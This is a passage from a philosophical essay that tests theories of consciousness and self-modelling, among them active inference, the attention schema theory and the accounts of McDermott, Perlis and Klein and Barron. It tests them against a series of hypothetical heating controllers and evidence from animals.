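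In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) combine the minimal thermodynamic conditions for being alive with the idea that consciousness arises from within, and suggest that the combination is enough to attribute feeling. Whether this covers the battery device depends on what being alive requires. The device keeps itself running, but it does not grow, repair its casing or make any of its own parts.

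A different difficulty arises even for living bodies. Ignacio Cea (2026), in *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood*, points out that the nervous system keeps anticipating and regulating the body's needs during dreamless sleep. If that regulation involves the same kind of prediction, then prediction for survival cannot be what makes bodily selfhood felt. He suggests that felt selfhood might also involve adjusting the precision of bodily errors from moment to moment, and a self-model that extends into the future and includes alternatives. The battery device resembles the sleeping body. It predicts the result of its current mode, but it does not compare possible futures.

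### A model that reaches into the future

In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), the neuroscientist Karl Friston makes such a model the mark of consciousness. He starts from the broad claim that anything that keeps returning to its characteristic states behaves as if it were minimising surprise, which here means the negative logarithm of an event's probability under a model. A drop of oil in water, for example, keeps a measurable size, while a drop of ink disperses. Mathematically, minimising surprise amounts to inference. But Friston thinks that probably not all inference is conscious. A virus adapts to its surroundings, for instance, but probably lacks the consciousness that a vegan has.

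His argument for the difference starts from the fact that an action's consequences come after it, so a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future. He calls this extension temporal thickness. The model must also cover the past, because the present must have a place within its span. When several actions are possible, the model contains several futures, and the system selects the action whose outcome it expects to be least surprising. Natural selection also operates on alternatives, but it does so in the present, among competing organisms, whereas a creature with a thick model selects among its possible actions internally before it acts.

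Friston concludes that it is more plausible to call such systems conscious, and that their consciousness includes self-consciousness because the futures they compare depend on what they do. Yet he also proposes that self-consciousness requires a model that distinguishes oneself from others. A planner that had never met another agent could meet the first requirement without the second, since it could model the consequences of its own actions without any notion of others.

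The on-off thermostat has no temporal thickness, because it responds only to the current reading and switch state. The estimating controller predicts six minutes ahead, but only for the command it has already chosen. The planning controller is the first of the six to compare possible futures.

Suppose that it has held the room at 16 °C overnight with the heater at 55% of full power, and that the room must reach 20 °C by six o'clock. Two explanations fit the power it has needed. It may be 5 °C outside with a heater of strength 20, since 5 + 0.55 × 20 = 16. It may also be 7.2 °C outside with a heater of strength 16, since 7.2 + 0.55 × 16 = 16. The controller calculates what would happen in each case:

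| | 5 °C outside, strength 20 | 7.2 °C outside, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full power from 4:23 | 20 °C at 5:33 | 20 °C at 6:00 |
| Full power from 4:49 | 20 °C at 6:00 | 19.2 °C at 6:00 |
| Full power for half an hour at midnight | room warms by 2.0 °C | room warms by 1.6 °C |

In active inference, a planner chooses between such schedules by their expected free energy. Whyte and colleagues divide it into three parts:

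expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is how much the observations expected under a plan differ from the preferred ones. Starting at 4:49 is riskier than starting at 4:23, because the room might reach only 19.2 °C. Ambiguity is how unreliable the readings would be under the plan. A fan blowing warm air unevenly over the sensor would increase it. Novelty is how much the system would learn about the settings of its own model by following the plan, and it counts in the plan's favour. The midnight test would barely affect the temperature at six, but it would show which heater strength is right. A planner that compared only temperatures would ignore this benefit.

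Even that plainer planner meets the condition as Friston words it, since it simulates several futures that differ in its own actions and selects the best. He calls consciousness "nothing more than inference about my future", so on his account the planner would seem to be conscious. But he applies his distinction to viruses and vegans, not machines, and says it remains to be seen whether it is useful. He also suggests that returning to the same states over long periods is a rough sign of having a thick model. His examples are his latte in the park every morning and midnight mass every Christmas. This sign is unreliable for devices, because a thermostat with a calendar that shuts it down every May has a yearly cycle but no model of the future.

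The main evidence for linking temporal depth with consciousness comes from people who lose consciousness. Friston observes that they respond only with reflexes, which deal with the present. Whyte and colleagues simulated part of this with a two-level model whose lower level tracked each tone in a sequence and whose upper level tracked the longer pattern. When they made the upper level's predictions about how the pattern would continue less precise, its large, late response to a broken pattern almost disappeared, but the lower level still responded to a single odd tone. Recordings from sleeping people show the same combination.

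But the late response disappears in both REM and non-REM sleep, and people often report dreams from REM sleep, so its absence is a poor sign that experience has stopped. Whyte and colleagues accept that their simulation does not itself explain why people lose consciousness in parts of sleep, and they suggest that non-REM sleep also disconnects the two levels from each other.

### Regulation and the comparison of possible actions

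Corcoran and colleagues use nearly the same feature to answer a different question, which is where cognition begins. They compare three imaginary creatures loosely modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*.

The simplest system expects to be surrounded by food. It keeps swimming while its readings improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse. It cannot use past experience or look ahead. It has been likened to the Homeostat, a machine Ashby built that restores its own stability. The on-off thermostat belongs at this level and is, if anything, simpler, because it compares each reading with fixed limits rather than with the previous reading.

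Another creature has an internal clock. The liquid around it thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy, and it learns to do its strenuous work by day. It keeps to this routine even on an unusually cold morning. A comparable heating controller would learn the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature and reduce its power shortly before the afternoon warmth arrived. Both anticipate, but neither models what would happen if it did something else.

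The last creature does. Before it chooses, it can work out how turning away would go if strong sunlight were drying up its food, and how it would go if there were little sun. It can also act to find out which situation it is in. Corcoran and colleagues say cognition begins here. The planning controller does the same when it evaluates each schedule under both explanations of the heating power, so it is the simplest of the six to meet their criterion for cognition.

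In *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, Kiverstein and Sims (2021) warn against crediting organisms with abilities that their lives do not require. They favour a lower threshold for cognition, set at anticipatory control of the body. On that view, an organism like the creature with the clock could be cognitive.

The disagreement matters for the thermostat case because neither side is trying to say where experience begins. Corcoran and colleagues repeatedly separate their account from claims about consciousness, noting for example that a horse growing its winter coat is not making a strategic decision. Comparing possible actions may well be a good mark of thinking, but to make it a mark of experience as well, Friston needs a reason to believe that thinking and experience begin at the same point. A planner's beliefs about the results of acting don't provide that reason,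 because they could guide a choice without there being anything it is like to have them.

### Minimal models of consciousness

One response is to make a weaker claim, as the philosopher Wanja Wiese does in arguing that the science of consciousness needs a minimal unifying model more than it needs another theory. Such a model would include only features that are necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, for consciousness, described generally enough for supporters of different theories to recognise them in their own. Wiese favours this approach partly because existing theories are hard to compare. Whyte and colleagues make the same complaint, observing that some theories explain why a person sees a particular thing, while others explain the difference between being awake and being under anaesthesia, or the sense of being a self.

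A minimal model lists only necessary features of consciousness, so it can only rule devices out. If those features included predictions that went beyond the present reading, the on-off thermostat would fail and the estimating controller would be the simplest remaining candidate. A supporter of the model could still consistently deny that the controller is conscious.

Whyte and colleagues built a minimal theory from what existing active inference models of perception, emotion and attention have in common. They propose that the contents of experience correspond to what a system infers about the world, its body or its brain. On this view, experience cannot change unless one of these inferences changes, but an inference can change without affecting experience.

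They then ask which inferences are conscious, and answer that a belief is conscious if it can inform a choice between courses of action. It must change slowly enough to stand apart from the constant flow of sensory signals and be precise enough to distinguish one possibility from another. They reached this condition by looking at what people do when they report an experience, since someone who says whether a faint light was present has to choose between two distinct answers.

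The estimating controller fails the condition because its estimate of the outside temperature feeds directly into a smooth adjustment of the heater, like a reflex. In the planning controller, the same estimate can determine whether heating starts at 4:23 or 4:49. The planning controller therefore seems to be the simplest of the six that satisfies the condition as written. But Whyte and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary and sufficient for humans and animals with similar brains. They are agnostic about systems very unlike us, so an unconscious planning controller would not refute their claim.

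Because of this caution, the theory does not settle whether the devices that are hardest to judge are conscious. It does make predictions about people. For example, if someone is about to move her eyes to one of two equally visible objects, she should experience the one she has selected sooner than the other. This result could support the theory for human vision, but it would not show whether the theory's condition for consciousness also applies to a heating controller.

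### A model that contains the knowledge that it exists

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, add a requirement that none of the six controllers meets. They offer three conditions under which active inference could model consciousness:

- The system has a generative model that simulates a reality and determines what it can know or act upon.
- Inferences compete to enter that model, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty succeed.
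- The system shares its beliefs throughout itself in a recurring loop, which they call epistemic depth.

*A beautiful loop* argues that, because of the loop, the world model of a layered system such as a brain contains the knowledge that it exists. The paper distinguishes this from self-consciousness. The knowledge belongs to the model as a whole, not to a particular part that stands for a self. The paper formally proposes a "hyper-model" that controls precision at every level, and so sets how much weight each part of the system gives to its evidence.

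A heating controller can meet the first two conditions in a small way. The estimating controller's equation limits what it can represent to the room, the heater and the weather. In the self-testing controller, "the heater is dead" and "it is very cold outside" compete to explain the same fall in temperature, and the test removes the uncertainty between them. A heating controller lacks the loop, however. Even the noise-monitoring filter adjusts only the weight of its sensor readings, which is a single weight in one part of the system.

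An engineer could supply the rest by adding another program to the self-calibrating controller. The program would track errors in the sensor readings, the predicted room temperature and the estimated heater strength. It would use all three sets of errors to set a weight for each source, then send the weights back to every part of the controller. The new weights would change the next errors, which would change the weights again.

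This controller's model contains numbers that describe how reliable its parts are, and those numbers affect everything the controller does. If such a loop is all that "the knowledge that it exists" means, the extended controller is the simplest device to qualify, and a few more lines of code have produced self-knowledge. Otherwise, the hyper-model does not yet specify what has to be added. A brain's loop spans many more levels, but the condition as worded sets no minimum number.

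Like the transitivity principle, the third condition does not require a system to model itself as an actor. A weather station that could not affect anything outside itself could still share its beliefs in a loop and control their precision. It would then meet the third condition but fail the self-model criterion.

### Boundaries around almost anything

Many of these accounts rely on the free energy principle, the general claim that whatever persists can be described as minimising surprise. Free energy is a quantity that is never lower than the surprise and that a system can calculate more easily. To apply the principle, one first has to say where the system ends, and the usual tool is a Markov blanket. This is a set of states that separates the internal states of a system from the external ones, in the sense that

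p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Once we know the blanket states, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside. For the on-off thermostat, the blanket could consist of the temperature of its metal strip and the setting of its heater. If we know both, also knowing the weather doesn't help us infer the stored bit.

Such boundaries are easy to find. Friston treats the surface of a cell's membrane as sensory states and the filaments beneath it as active states. One could also draw a blanket around an oil drop at its surface, or around the house and its thermostat at the outer walls. Corcoran and colleagues note that a complex organism may consist of blankets inside blankets. If a blanket and a tendency to persist were enough for a self, the house, the thermostat and the oil drop would each have one.

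Supporters of the principle can accept all of this and still deny that it makes oil drops conscious. Friston points out that the same predictive equations can simulate how single cells arrange themselves into patterns, with no suggestion that the cells are conscious. Whyte and colleagues say that their theory is consistent with unconscious creatures whose behaviour active inference governs. This answers the charge about oil drops, but it means that only the added condition, such as temporal depth, separates conscious systems from the rest. One could state that condition without mentioning free energy or blankets, by saying that a conscious system compares the predicted results of its own actions before it acts.

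A blanket might count only if the system maintains it. Corcoran and colleagues stress that an organism must act to maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The thermostat's casing was made in a factory and stays in place without the controller doing anything, so this requirement would exclude all six controllers and the battery device. It would not exclude bacteria, and it concerns how a system stays in existence rather than whether it models itself.

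Other replies restrict the theory to systems that actually carry out the inference. Seth mentions the suggestion that a fish's body is an implicit model of the water it swims in, but he sets such cases aside and concentrates on brain mechanisms that plausibly make explicit predictions. Corcoran and colleagues concede that a system can behave as though it minimised free energy without calculating it. They consider it an open question how literally to take the principle.

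Temporal depth needs the same restriction. An engineer could calculate the best starting time for every combination of room temperature and weather and store the answers in a table. For a room at 16 °C with 5 °C outside, the entry would be 4:49. A device using the table would start the heater exactly when the planning controller does, and an observer could describe it as choosing the least surprising future, but it would not compare any futures. If the engineer changed the planning controller's stored heater strength from 20 to 16 just before it made its plan, it would start at 2:47 instead. The table contains no heater strength for her to change. Friston requires a system's internal dynamics to reach into the past and the future, which suggests that he would not count the table, although its behaviour is the same.

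## Applying the theories on which the self must be depicted in a particular way

A planning controller must represent its own heater to compare schedules, but many ordinary machines also represent themselves. A computer that takes an inventory of office furniture may list itself and predict that a smaller machine will replace it in six months. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott counts this as a real self-model because the computer uses it to predict something that happens to be itself. Few people would say that the inventory entry makes the computer conscious, so several theories also specify how the model must represent the self.

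### A model that the system takes for reality

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies that selves exist as things in the world. He holds that there are only systems with self-models, some of which are transparent. A representation is transparent if the system cannot tell by introspection that it is a representation, and so seems to be in direct contact with what it represents. Someone looking at a cup ordinarily experiences a cup, not a visual model of one. A person with a phantom limb may feel an arm, rather than a model of one, even though she knows the arm is missing. Her thoughts, by contrast, are usually opaque, because she can tell that she is thinking and might be wrong.

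According to Metzinger, a system experiences being someone when its self-model is transparent and belongs to a single model of a world that the system represents as present. The planning controller has a very small model of this kind. Its equation covers the weather, the room and the heater, and the controller keeps the current temperature of 16 °C separate from the temperatures it calculates for six o'clock. It also treats its stored heater strength of 20 as a fact, because no part of it can represent that the number is an estimate. Does that make its self-model transparent?

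If "cannot recognise" means only that recognition never happens, the controller's model is transparent, but so is the furniture inventory. Metzinger means something more demanding. For him, a representation is more transparent the less of the earlier processing behind it is available to introspective attention. He also applies the term only to conscious representations, and counts unconscious ones as neither transparent nor opaque. The controller lacks the introspective attention that the term presupposes. And because the term also presupposes consciousness, a device's inability to recognise its model as a model cannot show that the device is conscious.

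An engineer could add a rudimentary form of the capacity by letting the controller look up how it had calculated its estimate of the outside temperature and give the estimate less weight when the data were poor. If it could not do the same for its estimate of its heater strength, its model of the weather would resemble an opaque representation and its model of itself a transparent one. Letting it inspect the second calculation as well would improve its self-model but, on Metzinger's theory, leave it with less of a sense of self, so a better self-model does not always bring a controller closer to having a phenomenal self.

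### A simplified model of attention

According to the attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed in 2011, the model has to depict attention. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition among signals in the brain, in which the winners have much more influence on memory and behaviour. They propose that the brain uses a simplified model of this competition, the attention schema, to control it, much as it uses a model of the body to control the arm.

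The brain's model of the body tracks where the arm is without representing muscle fibres. The attention schema likewise leaves out neurons and competing signals. It depicts attention as something that takes hold of an object and makes it possible to act on that object, but it doesn't depict the mechanism. A brain that relies on this description will conclude that it has a mysterious, non-physical awareness. To conclude "I am aware of the apple", the brain also has to link the attention schema with its models of itself and of the apple.

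Graziano and Webb argue that the brain almost certainly has an attention schema because efficient control requires an internal model. The on-off thermostat is a counterexample to that premise as a general claim about control. But what a brain needs to attend to changes with its task, and Wentworth's repaired theorem implies that a model is needed when tasks vary enough.

None of the six controllers has an attention schema. Each has one temperature sensor, so it has no competing readings to choose between. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes a predictive-processing version of attention schema theory, in which attention is how much weight each signal gets. On that version, the noise-monitoring filter has a minimal form of attention but no model of how the weight of its readings changes.

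### The smallest device with an attention schema

Suppose a heating controller has sensors in a nursery, in a kitchen and on a water pipe, but can process only one reading at a time. Each signal's strength depends on how much the reading has just changed, and the strongest signal controls the heater. The controller has to keep the nursery at 20 °C, and the nursery's signal has a strength of 1. Somebody opens the oven, and the kitchen's signal jumps to 3 and then halves every five minutes. The kitchen's signal controls the heater until it falls to the nursery's level, which takes 5 log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 minutes. The heater stays off throughout because the kitchen is warm, and the nursery cools by about 1 °C if it is 5 °C outside.

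The controller can also record which sensor has control and how long such captures usually last. When the record shows that the kitchen sensor has control and will probably keep it for eight minutes, the controller adds 2.5 to the strength of the nursery sensor's signal, which raises it to 3.5 and returns control to the nursery sensor. A permanent bonus of 2.5 would also stop the kitchen sensor from taking control, but it would block an equally strong signal from the pipe sensor when the pipe was about to freeze. With the record, the controller can let the pipe sensor keep control.

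If an engineer changed the record to "nursery" while the kitchen had control, the controller would add nothing and the nursery would get cold. The record therefore works as a model of the selection, and it can be wrong. It is also simplified, because it leaves out the signal strengths that decide the competition.

The device still needs a way to report. A short program could combine the device's model of itself, its record of the selection and the selected reading into a sentence such as "I have hold of the kitchen's warmth". If somebody asked how it took hold of the warmth, the device would have no information to answer with.

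Whether this amounts to a claim of awareness depends on what else such a claim requires. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, traces such claims through four stages: the thing modelled, the model, a network that handles concepts, and speech. The heating device has no concepts, so its sentence only labels the contents of its record. Graziano and Webb also require the model to depict the self as both a mental and a physical agent. A contributor to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* doubts the need for a rich, autobiographical self-model, because a sense of self seems to appear in early infancy. The device comes closer to meeting the theory if a simpler self-model is enough.

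Elsewhere Graziano makes clear that what a machine claims about itself depends on what its self-model depicts. He imagines a machine that tracks its attention using a model of a moray eel darting about the world. This machine would claim to have an eel rather than awareness. A machine with no attention would claim to be conscious if its self-model depicted a non-physical inner essence.

### The evidence for an attention schema

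If awareness is the brain's model of its attention, people should be able to attend to something without being aware of it, but they should then control their attention less well. Graziano and Webb cite an experiment by McCormick in which a brief cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other. When people were aware of the cue, they could move their attention to the other side. When they were unaware of it, their attention stayed where the cue had been and they did worse, like the heating device when its record was wrong.

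In another experiment, people identified letters in the centre of a screen while dots moved at the edge. The dots disrupted the task most when the movement was too faint for people to notice. Graziano and Webb conclude that people could suppress their attention to the movement only when they were aware of it. But noticeable movement is also a stronger signal, so a mechanism that suppressed every distracting signal above a certain strength would produce the same result without a model of attention.

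Later studies have had mixed results. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, people who had received misleading unconscious cues did not shift their attention to the alternative location, which is what the theory predicts. *A Cue from the Unconscious* points out that McCormick's participants first had to overcome the pull of a cue at the edge of the screen. It cites preliminary evidence that unseen arrows in the centre can direct attention when nothing else has captured it, although arrows may do this by reflex. The theory could allow for some control without awareness, as long as awareness improves that control. The results also fit any other theory on which people can use conscious information more flexibly than unconscious information.

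Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether such a model helps with understanding others. They trained networks to sort pictures into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, using 1,912 images for training and 730 for testing. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, which counted for 5% of their training objective, while sorting counted for the other 95%.

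The researchers saved each network's pattern of attention for each of the 730 test images and made a scrambled copy of each pattern. Other networks then had to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. They trained on 1,314 labelled examples and were tested on another 146. Networks that had learned to predict their own attention were more accurate, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to judge. In a third experiment, an attention schema helped pairs of networks paint a scene together. The benefit was specific to tasks that involved another network's attention, so a general increase in complexity did not explain it.

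This is good evidence that modelling one's own attention can be useful. People can also distinguish real records of someone's gaze from scrambled ones without feedback, whereas the networks needed hundreds of labelled examples. The networks' advantage may have arisen because a system that has to predict itself becomes simpler and more regular. The heating device could make its selection perfectly predictable by always choosing the nursery, but the pipe might then freeze. None of the experiments tests whether having such a model leads a system to claim inner awareness, since the networks made no claims about themselves.

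### A self that its own model cannot predict

McDermott's theory requires a self-model that depicts its owner as having sensations, unquestionable preferences and free choice. To argue that the model must include free choice, he describes a robot next to a bomb with a lit fuse. In the robot's model of the situation, the symbol R stands for the robot itself. The model predicts that the bomb will explode, but whether R will be destroyed depends on whether the robot decides to roll away, and the robot makes that decision partly by consulting the model's prediction. If the robot tried to predict its decision by simulating itself on a faster computer, the simulated robot would also look for a faster computer, and so on.

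The robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves. It therefore has to treat its own action as open, even though the action has causes like everything else. McDermott defines free will as making decisions using a causal model in which the symbol for oneself is exempt from causal laws.

He says that the robot could not coherently contain a complete model of itself. This goes too far, because a program can contain a full copy of its own code. But the robot cannot finish running the copy before it decides, and even if it could, it might act against the result. So it needs the exemption only for the decision it is making now, and could still predict what it will do next week.

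The planning controller treats its present decision as open in this way. It calculates what would happen under each schedule, but nothing in its equation predicts which schedule it will choose. However, it has no beliefs about whether its choices have causes. McDermott calls a creature a borderline case if a built-in blind spot prevents the question from arising for it, and the controller fits that description.

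The planning controller also has a goal, reaching 20 °C by six, and no reason for having it. McDermott argues that every chain of reasons ends in such a goal. A robot may avoid burning buildings because it dislikes heat, without having any reason to dislike heat. He thinks a pump that keeps a swimming pool's water moving has no preferences, however persistently it works, and that conflicting goals make preferences necessary. The controller would therefore come closer to having preferences if it also had to save fuel, since it would then need to store how much fuel a degree of warmth was worth.

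The controller lacks sensations because its model includes the room's temperature but not its own readings. McDermott uses the example of a stick that looks bent in water to explain what it would need. People use the output of their visual system as information about both the stick and their own vision, so they can say that the stick looks bent even when they know it is straight. A controller could do something similar if sunlight made its sensor read 26 °C in a room that its model correctly represented as 20 °C. It would have to store the reading as an event in its own sensing, so that it could report that the room seemed to be at 26 °C.

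To explain why sensations seem to have qualities that nobody can describe, McDermott imagines a robot that can judge which colours are alike but has no access to how it does so. Asked how it knows that a house is green, it can say only that the house looks like other green things, so it will believe that green things share a quality it cannot analyse. A heating controller would be in the same position if it classified readings as "cold" by comparing them with stored examples, without access to the comparison. With more access, the robot could explain more of its judgements but not all of them, since even if it could inspect its own binary code, it could not say how it tells a 1 from a 0.

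McDermott himself applies the theory to thermostats. Under the theory, an ordinary thermostat reacts to high temperatures without being conscious of them, but one that "modeled itself in terms of sensations" would be conscious. Even that thermostat would not be conscious of a reading that failed to reach its self-model.

With these additions, the planning controller would have a small version of each thing McDermott requires. A defender of his theory could still exclude it, because McDermott wants the self-model's conclusions to be available for "general-purpose inferences", and the controller uses its conclusions only for heating. But McDermott admits that he does not know exactly what general-purpose inference is, so this exclusion rests on the least developed part of his theory.

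### Reference to the act of referring

In *Consciousness as Self-Function*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis makes the stronger claim that a certain kind of self-reference is itself the most basic experience. He imagines an experience of an apple losing its redness, then its shape, and finally even the knowledge that an apple is there. If anything remains, he suggests, it is a bare sense of "here I am", which he calls the ur-quale, or original felt quality. But even if each quality can be removed while others remain, it does not follow that experience could survive the loss of all of them. Perlis only tentatively suggests that it could, and Metzinger has since studied reports of experience from which even the self is missing.

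According to Perlis, the process behind the ur-quale is strong self-reference, in which a system refers to itself as the thing doing that very referring. "This sentence has five words" does not qualify, because it refers to nothing until a reader interprets it. Nor does a robot named Ralph that stores "Ralph is American", since it could store the same fact about another robot. Perlis gives three conditions for a system to refer to itself strongly by performing an action:

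1. The system models its performance of the action.
2. This modelling is part of the performance.
3. The model represents the fact that the modelling is part of the performance.

Perlis argues that intelligent agents need this ability in order to meet deadlines. Suppose Ralph needs a new arm within 24 hours. He must not spend too long deciding how to order it, so he has to monitor his reasoning. Monitoring also takes time, and so would monitoring the monitoring. Perlis concludes that Ralph has to treat all of this as one process that takes its own duration into account.

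The planning controller has a deadline too. If it began comparing its schedules at 4:45 and took 11 minutes, it would finish at 4:56, seven minutes after the latest time heating could start. But an alarm that stopped all planning at 4:40 would solve this without any self-reference, because the alarm runs alongside the planner and takes none of its time. The alarm could not determine whether a few more minutes of planning would be worthwhile. To do that, the controller could use a record of how much its plans had improved with extra time. Such a record is a self-model, but not a strongly self-referring one.

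Strong self-reference may also be easier to build than Perlis suggests. The controller could store the entry "planning takes 11 minutes, including half a minute to consult this entry" and use it to decide when to begin. The entry models the planning, consulting the entry is part of the planning, and the entry represents that fact. The controller therefore seems to meet all three conditions as worded, with only two numbers and a label. Perlis could object that only the designer gives the label its meaning, since the controller would use the half-minute figure in the same way whatever that time was spent on. He calls the conditions rough guides and says he has no technically precise definition. Until there is one, the entry counts against the conditions as worded, but not necessarily against the idea behind them.

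### Explaining the belief or the experience

Even if one of these theories fully explained why a system believed it was conscious, it might not explain why the system was conscious. McDermott quotes the philosopher Joseph Levine, who thinks a physical theory must explain why seeing red feels the way it does. McDermott agrees that his theory cannot explain why a red traffic light looks the way it does. In his view, the theory explains why people cannot give up the belief that the light looks that way, and nothing else needs explaining. The brain's data do not have to be red, just as a book about Godzilla does not have to be taller than a building.

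Graziano argues for this reply as follows. Suppose Bob says he is experiencing an apple. He can say so only if his brain contains information describing him as having that experience. He cannot report the complicated pattern of blood flow in his brain, because his brain has no accessible model of it. So a theory on which brain activity produces a feeling must also explain how the feeling acts on the neurons that make Bob talk about it. Otherwise the feeling is not the reason for what he says. If a model of attention is enough to explain Bob's words, an additional feeling is not needed to explain them.

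This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks brain activity produces a feeling as something further, but less so for someone who identifies the feeling with a brain process. A thermometer responds to heat by responding to the motion of molecules, and needs no second sensor for the heat. Likewise, neurons that respond to the right brain process would already be responding to the feeling.

On Graziano's theory, the model depicts attention, which is real but lacks the ghostly properties that people ascribe to their awareness. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have given almost everyone the same model of something that does not exist, and he prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion.

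Critics can answer that this distinction between how something seems and how it is does not apply to pain. If someone seems to herself to be in agony, that is already agony, so an explanation of the seeming has to explain the experience. McDermott would say that the seeming is a belief, and that a belief is a computational state. If a belief requires only a stored value that guides behaviour, a controller could believe that the nursery feels cold to it as soon as an engineer gave it the right entry. If a belief also requires an understanding of what "feels" means, the controller does not have one, and the theory of belief is what rules out its being conscious.

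McDermott says that the evidence for his view would be a complete computational explanation of every report of a sensation and every belief in free choice, and that no such explanation exists yet. It would show that nothing more is needed to account for what people say. Concluding that there is nothing more also requires assuming that experience is something we infer to explain what people say. McDermott's opponents reject that assumption because they think we know about experience directly, and they want experience itself explained.

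*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* defines conscious awareness in its machine as the receipt of a broadcast by all the machine's processors, but acknowledges that a definition does not prove the machine conscious in the ordinary sense. McDermott cannot make the same qualification, because he holds that self-modelling alone creates the quality of a mental state. He is replying to Lycan, who held that monitoring a state only makes someone aware of a quality it already had. McDermott would therefore have to accept that a thermostat felt the cold if an engineer gave it the self-model he describes.

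## Checking whether consciousness requires a self-model

An ordinary thermostat lacks the self-model McDermott describes and fails the self-model criterion. This rules out consciousness only if self-modelling is necessary for it. A counterexample would be a case of experience without a self-model, but it is hard to be sure both that experience is present and that a self-model is absent.

### Animals and infants

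Higher-order theories face a similar problem, because they require a conscious creature to represent its own mental states. Critics have often objected that this requirement would implausibly deny experience to many animals, perhaps all, as Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*. Chalmers thinks a dog might well have visual experiences without being able to monitor them. People, too, seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about it. Kiverstein (2007) says in *Consciousness, the Minimal Self, and Brain* that infants probably think very little about their experiences but still have them.

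Carruthers accepts the conclusion that most animals probably have no experiences. He adds that experience matters less to ordinary human behaviour than people suppose. If he is right, the fact that a dog behaves like us is weaker evidence that it has experiences than it seems. But most people are more confident that dogs feel pain than they are of any theory about thoughts, so they will count this conclusion against his theory.

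Other higher-order theorists reply that the representations can be much simpler than Carruthers supposes. Experiments on honeybees show how hard it is to tell whether an animal has even simple ones. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron describe an experiment in which bees chose between two visual patterns. They got a reward for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but could also leave without choosing. Bees that could leave did better overall, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart, so they seemed to know when they were unsure. Klein and Barron point out that a bee might instead leave whenever both patterns attract it equally. Such a bee would appear to monitor its uncertainty but would not represent it.

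A creature can meet the self-model criterion without thinking about its own experience. A dog that jumps a ditch does not have to think about its vision, but it plausibly has some model of the ditch and of what its legs can do. Dogs are therefore poor counterexamples, and infants probably are too, because they have to cope with the sensory effects of their own movements. A jellyfish more plausibly lacks a self-model. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and actively hunt, but each sense organ separately influences the muscles near it, and no central process could combine the results. However, almost nobody is confident that a jellyfish has experiences. In simpler animals, the evidence for experience weakens along with the evidence for a self-model.

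### A model of a moving body

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker has proposed a reason why consciousness and a self-model might go together. An animal that moves about has to choose a target, choose an action and rank its needs, and these choices affect one another. Merker argues that making them in one place saves energy. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), he describes a decision-making centre inside a neural map of the body, which is itself inside a neural map of the world. All three share a system of coordinates centred on the animal. The animal then confronts a world from inside a body, which he considers typical of a creature with experiences. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013), he places this "reality model" below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex supplies provisional information, from which the model extracts a single best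 estimate of what the animal senses, needs and is doing.

Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, extend Merker's proposal to insects. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. The vertebrate midbrain, a small region beneath the cortex, models the moving animal in its environment.
2. In vertebrates, these midbrain mechanisms are sufficient for consciousness.
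3. The insect brain has mechanisms that do the same job.
4. So those mechanisms are probably sufficient for consciousness in insects.

For the second step, Klein and Barron rely on evidence from damaged and anaesthetised human brains. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but they find no part of the cortex that the capacity for experience reliably depends on. Damage to the midbrain does affect that capacity. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and renewed activity below the cortex predicts recovery from anaesthesia and coma.

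The argument for insects rests on reafference, the sensory input that an animal's own actions produce. If a bee facing a flower turns 30 degrees to the right, the flower should appear 30 degrees to its left. If the flower appears 40 degrees to the left, something else, such as a gust of wind, must have caused the extra 10 degrees. Klein and Barron argue that an animal with several spatial senses does better to make this correction once, in a shared model, than separately for each sense, because each sense provides different information about how the body is moving. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines this information in vertebrates. The central complex does the same in insects, which need it to orient themselves and reach for things. Other circuits add information about whether the insect is hungry and what it has learned about an object.

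In 2007, Merker excluded insects because he accepted an older view that the nerve centres in an insect's body segments select its actions locally. Klein and Barron answer that a small, chemically specific injury near the central complex can completely remove an insect's voluntary control of its behaviour. Merker now thinks they have gone a long way towards making insect experience plausible.

### How much of the criterion the theory includes

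Of the scientific theories, Klein and Barron's comes closest to the self-model criterion, and it includes all five conditions in some form. Three are straightforward: an insect's brain contains a model (condition 1), the model covers the objects around the insect (condition 2), and the insect uses it to select actions (condition 5). Klein and Barron use "model" in a lightweight sense that doesn't require a stored picture, but an insect's model still passes one of the harder tests for a controller's model, which was to keep working without its sensor. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) reports that an insect's brain can maintain its heading after temporarily losing the external reference it was steering by.

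Condition 3, that the system has a place in the model, holds in a weaker form than their earlier paper suggests. In 2016 they wrote of an organism representing itself and its place in the world. By 2025 they claim only that an insect represents the world "from here", without representing itself as a self. A photograph also shows the world from a particular place without showing the camera, but a bee's brain also works out how the bee's own movement should change the view.

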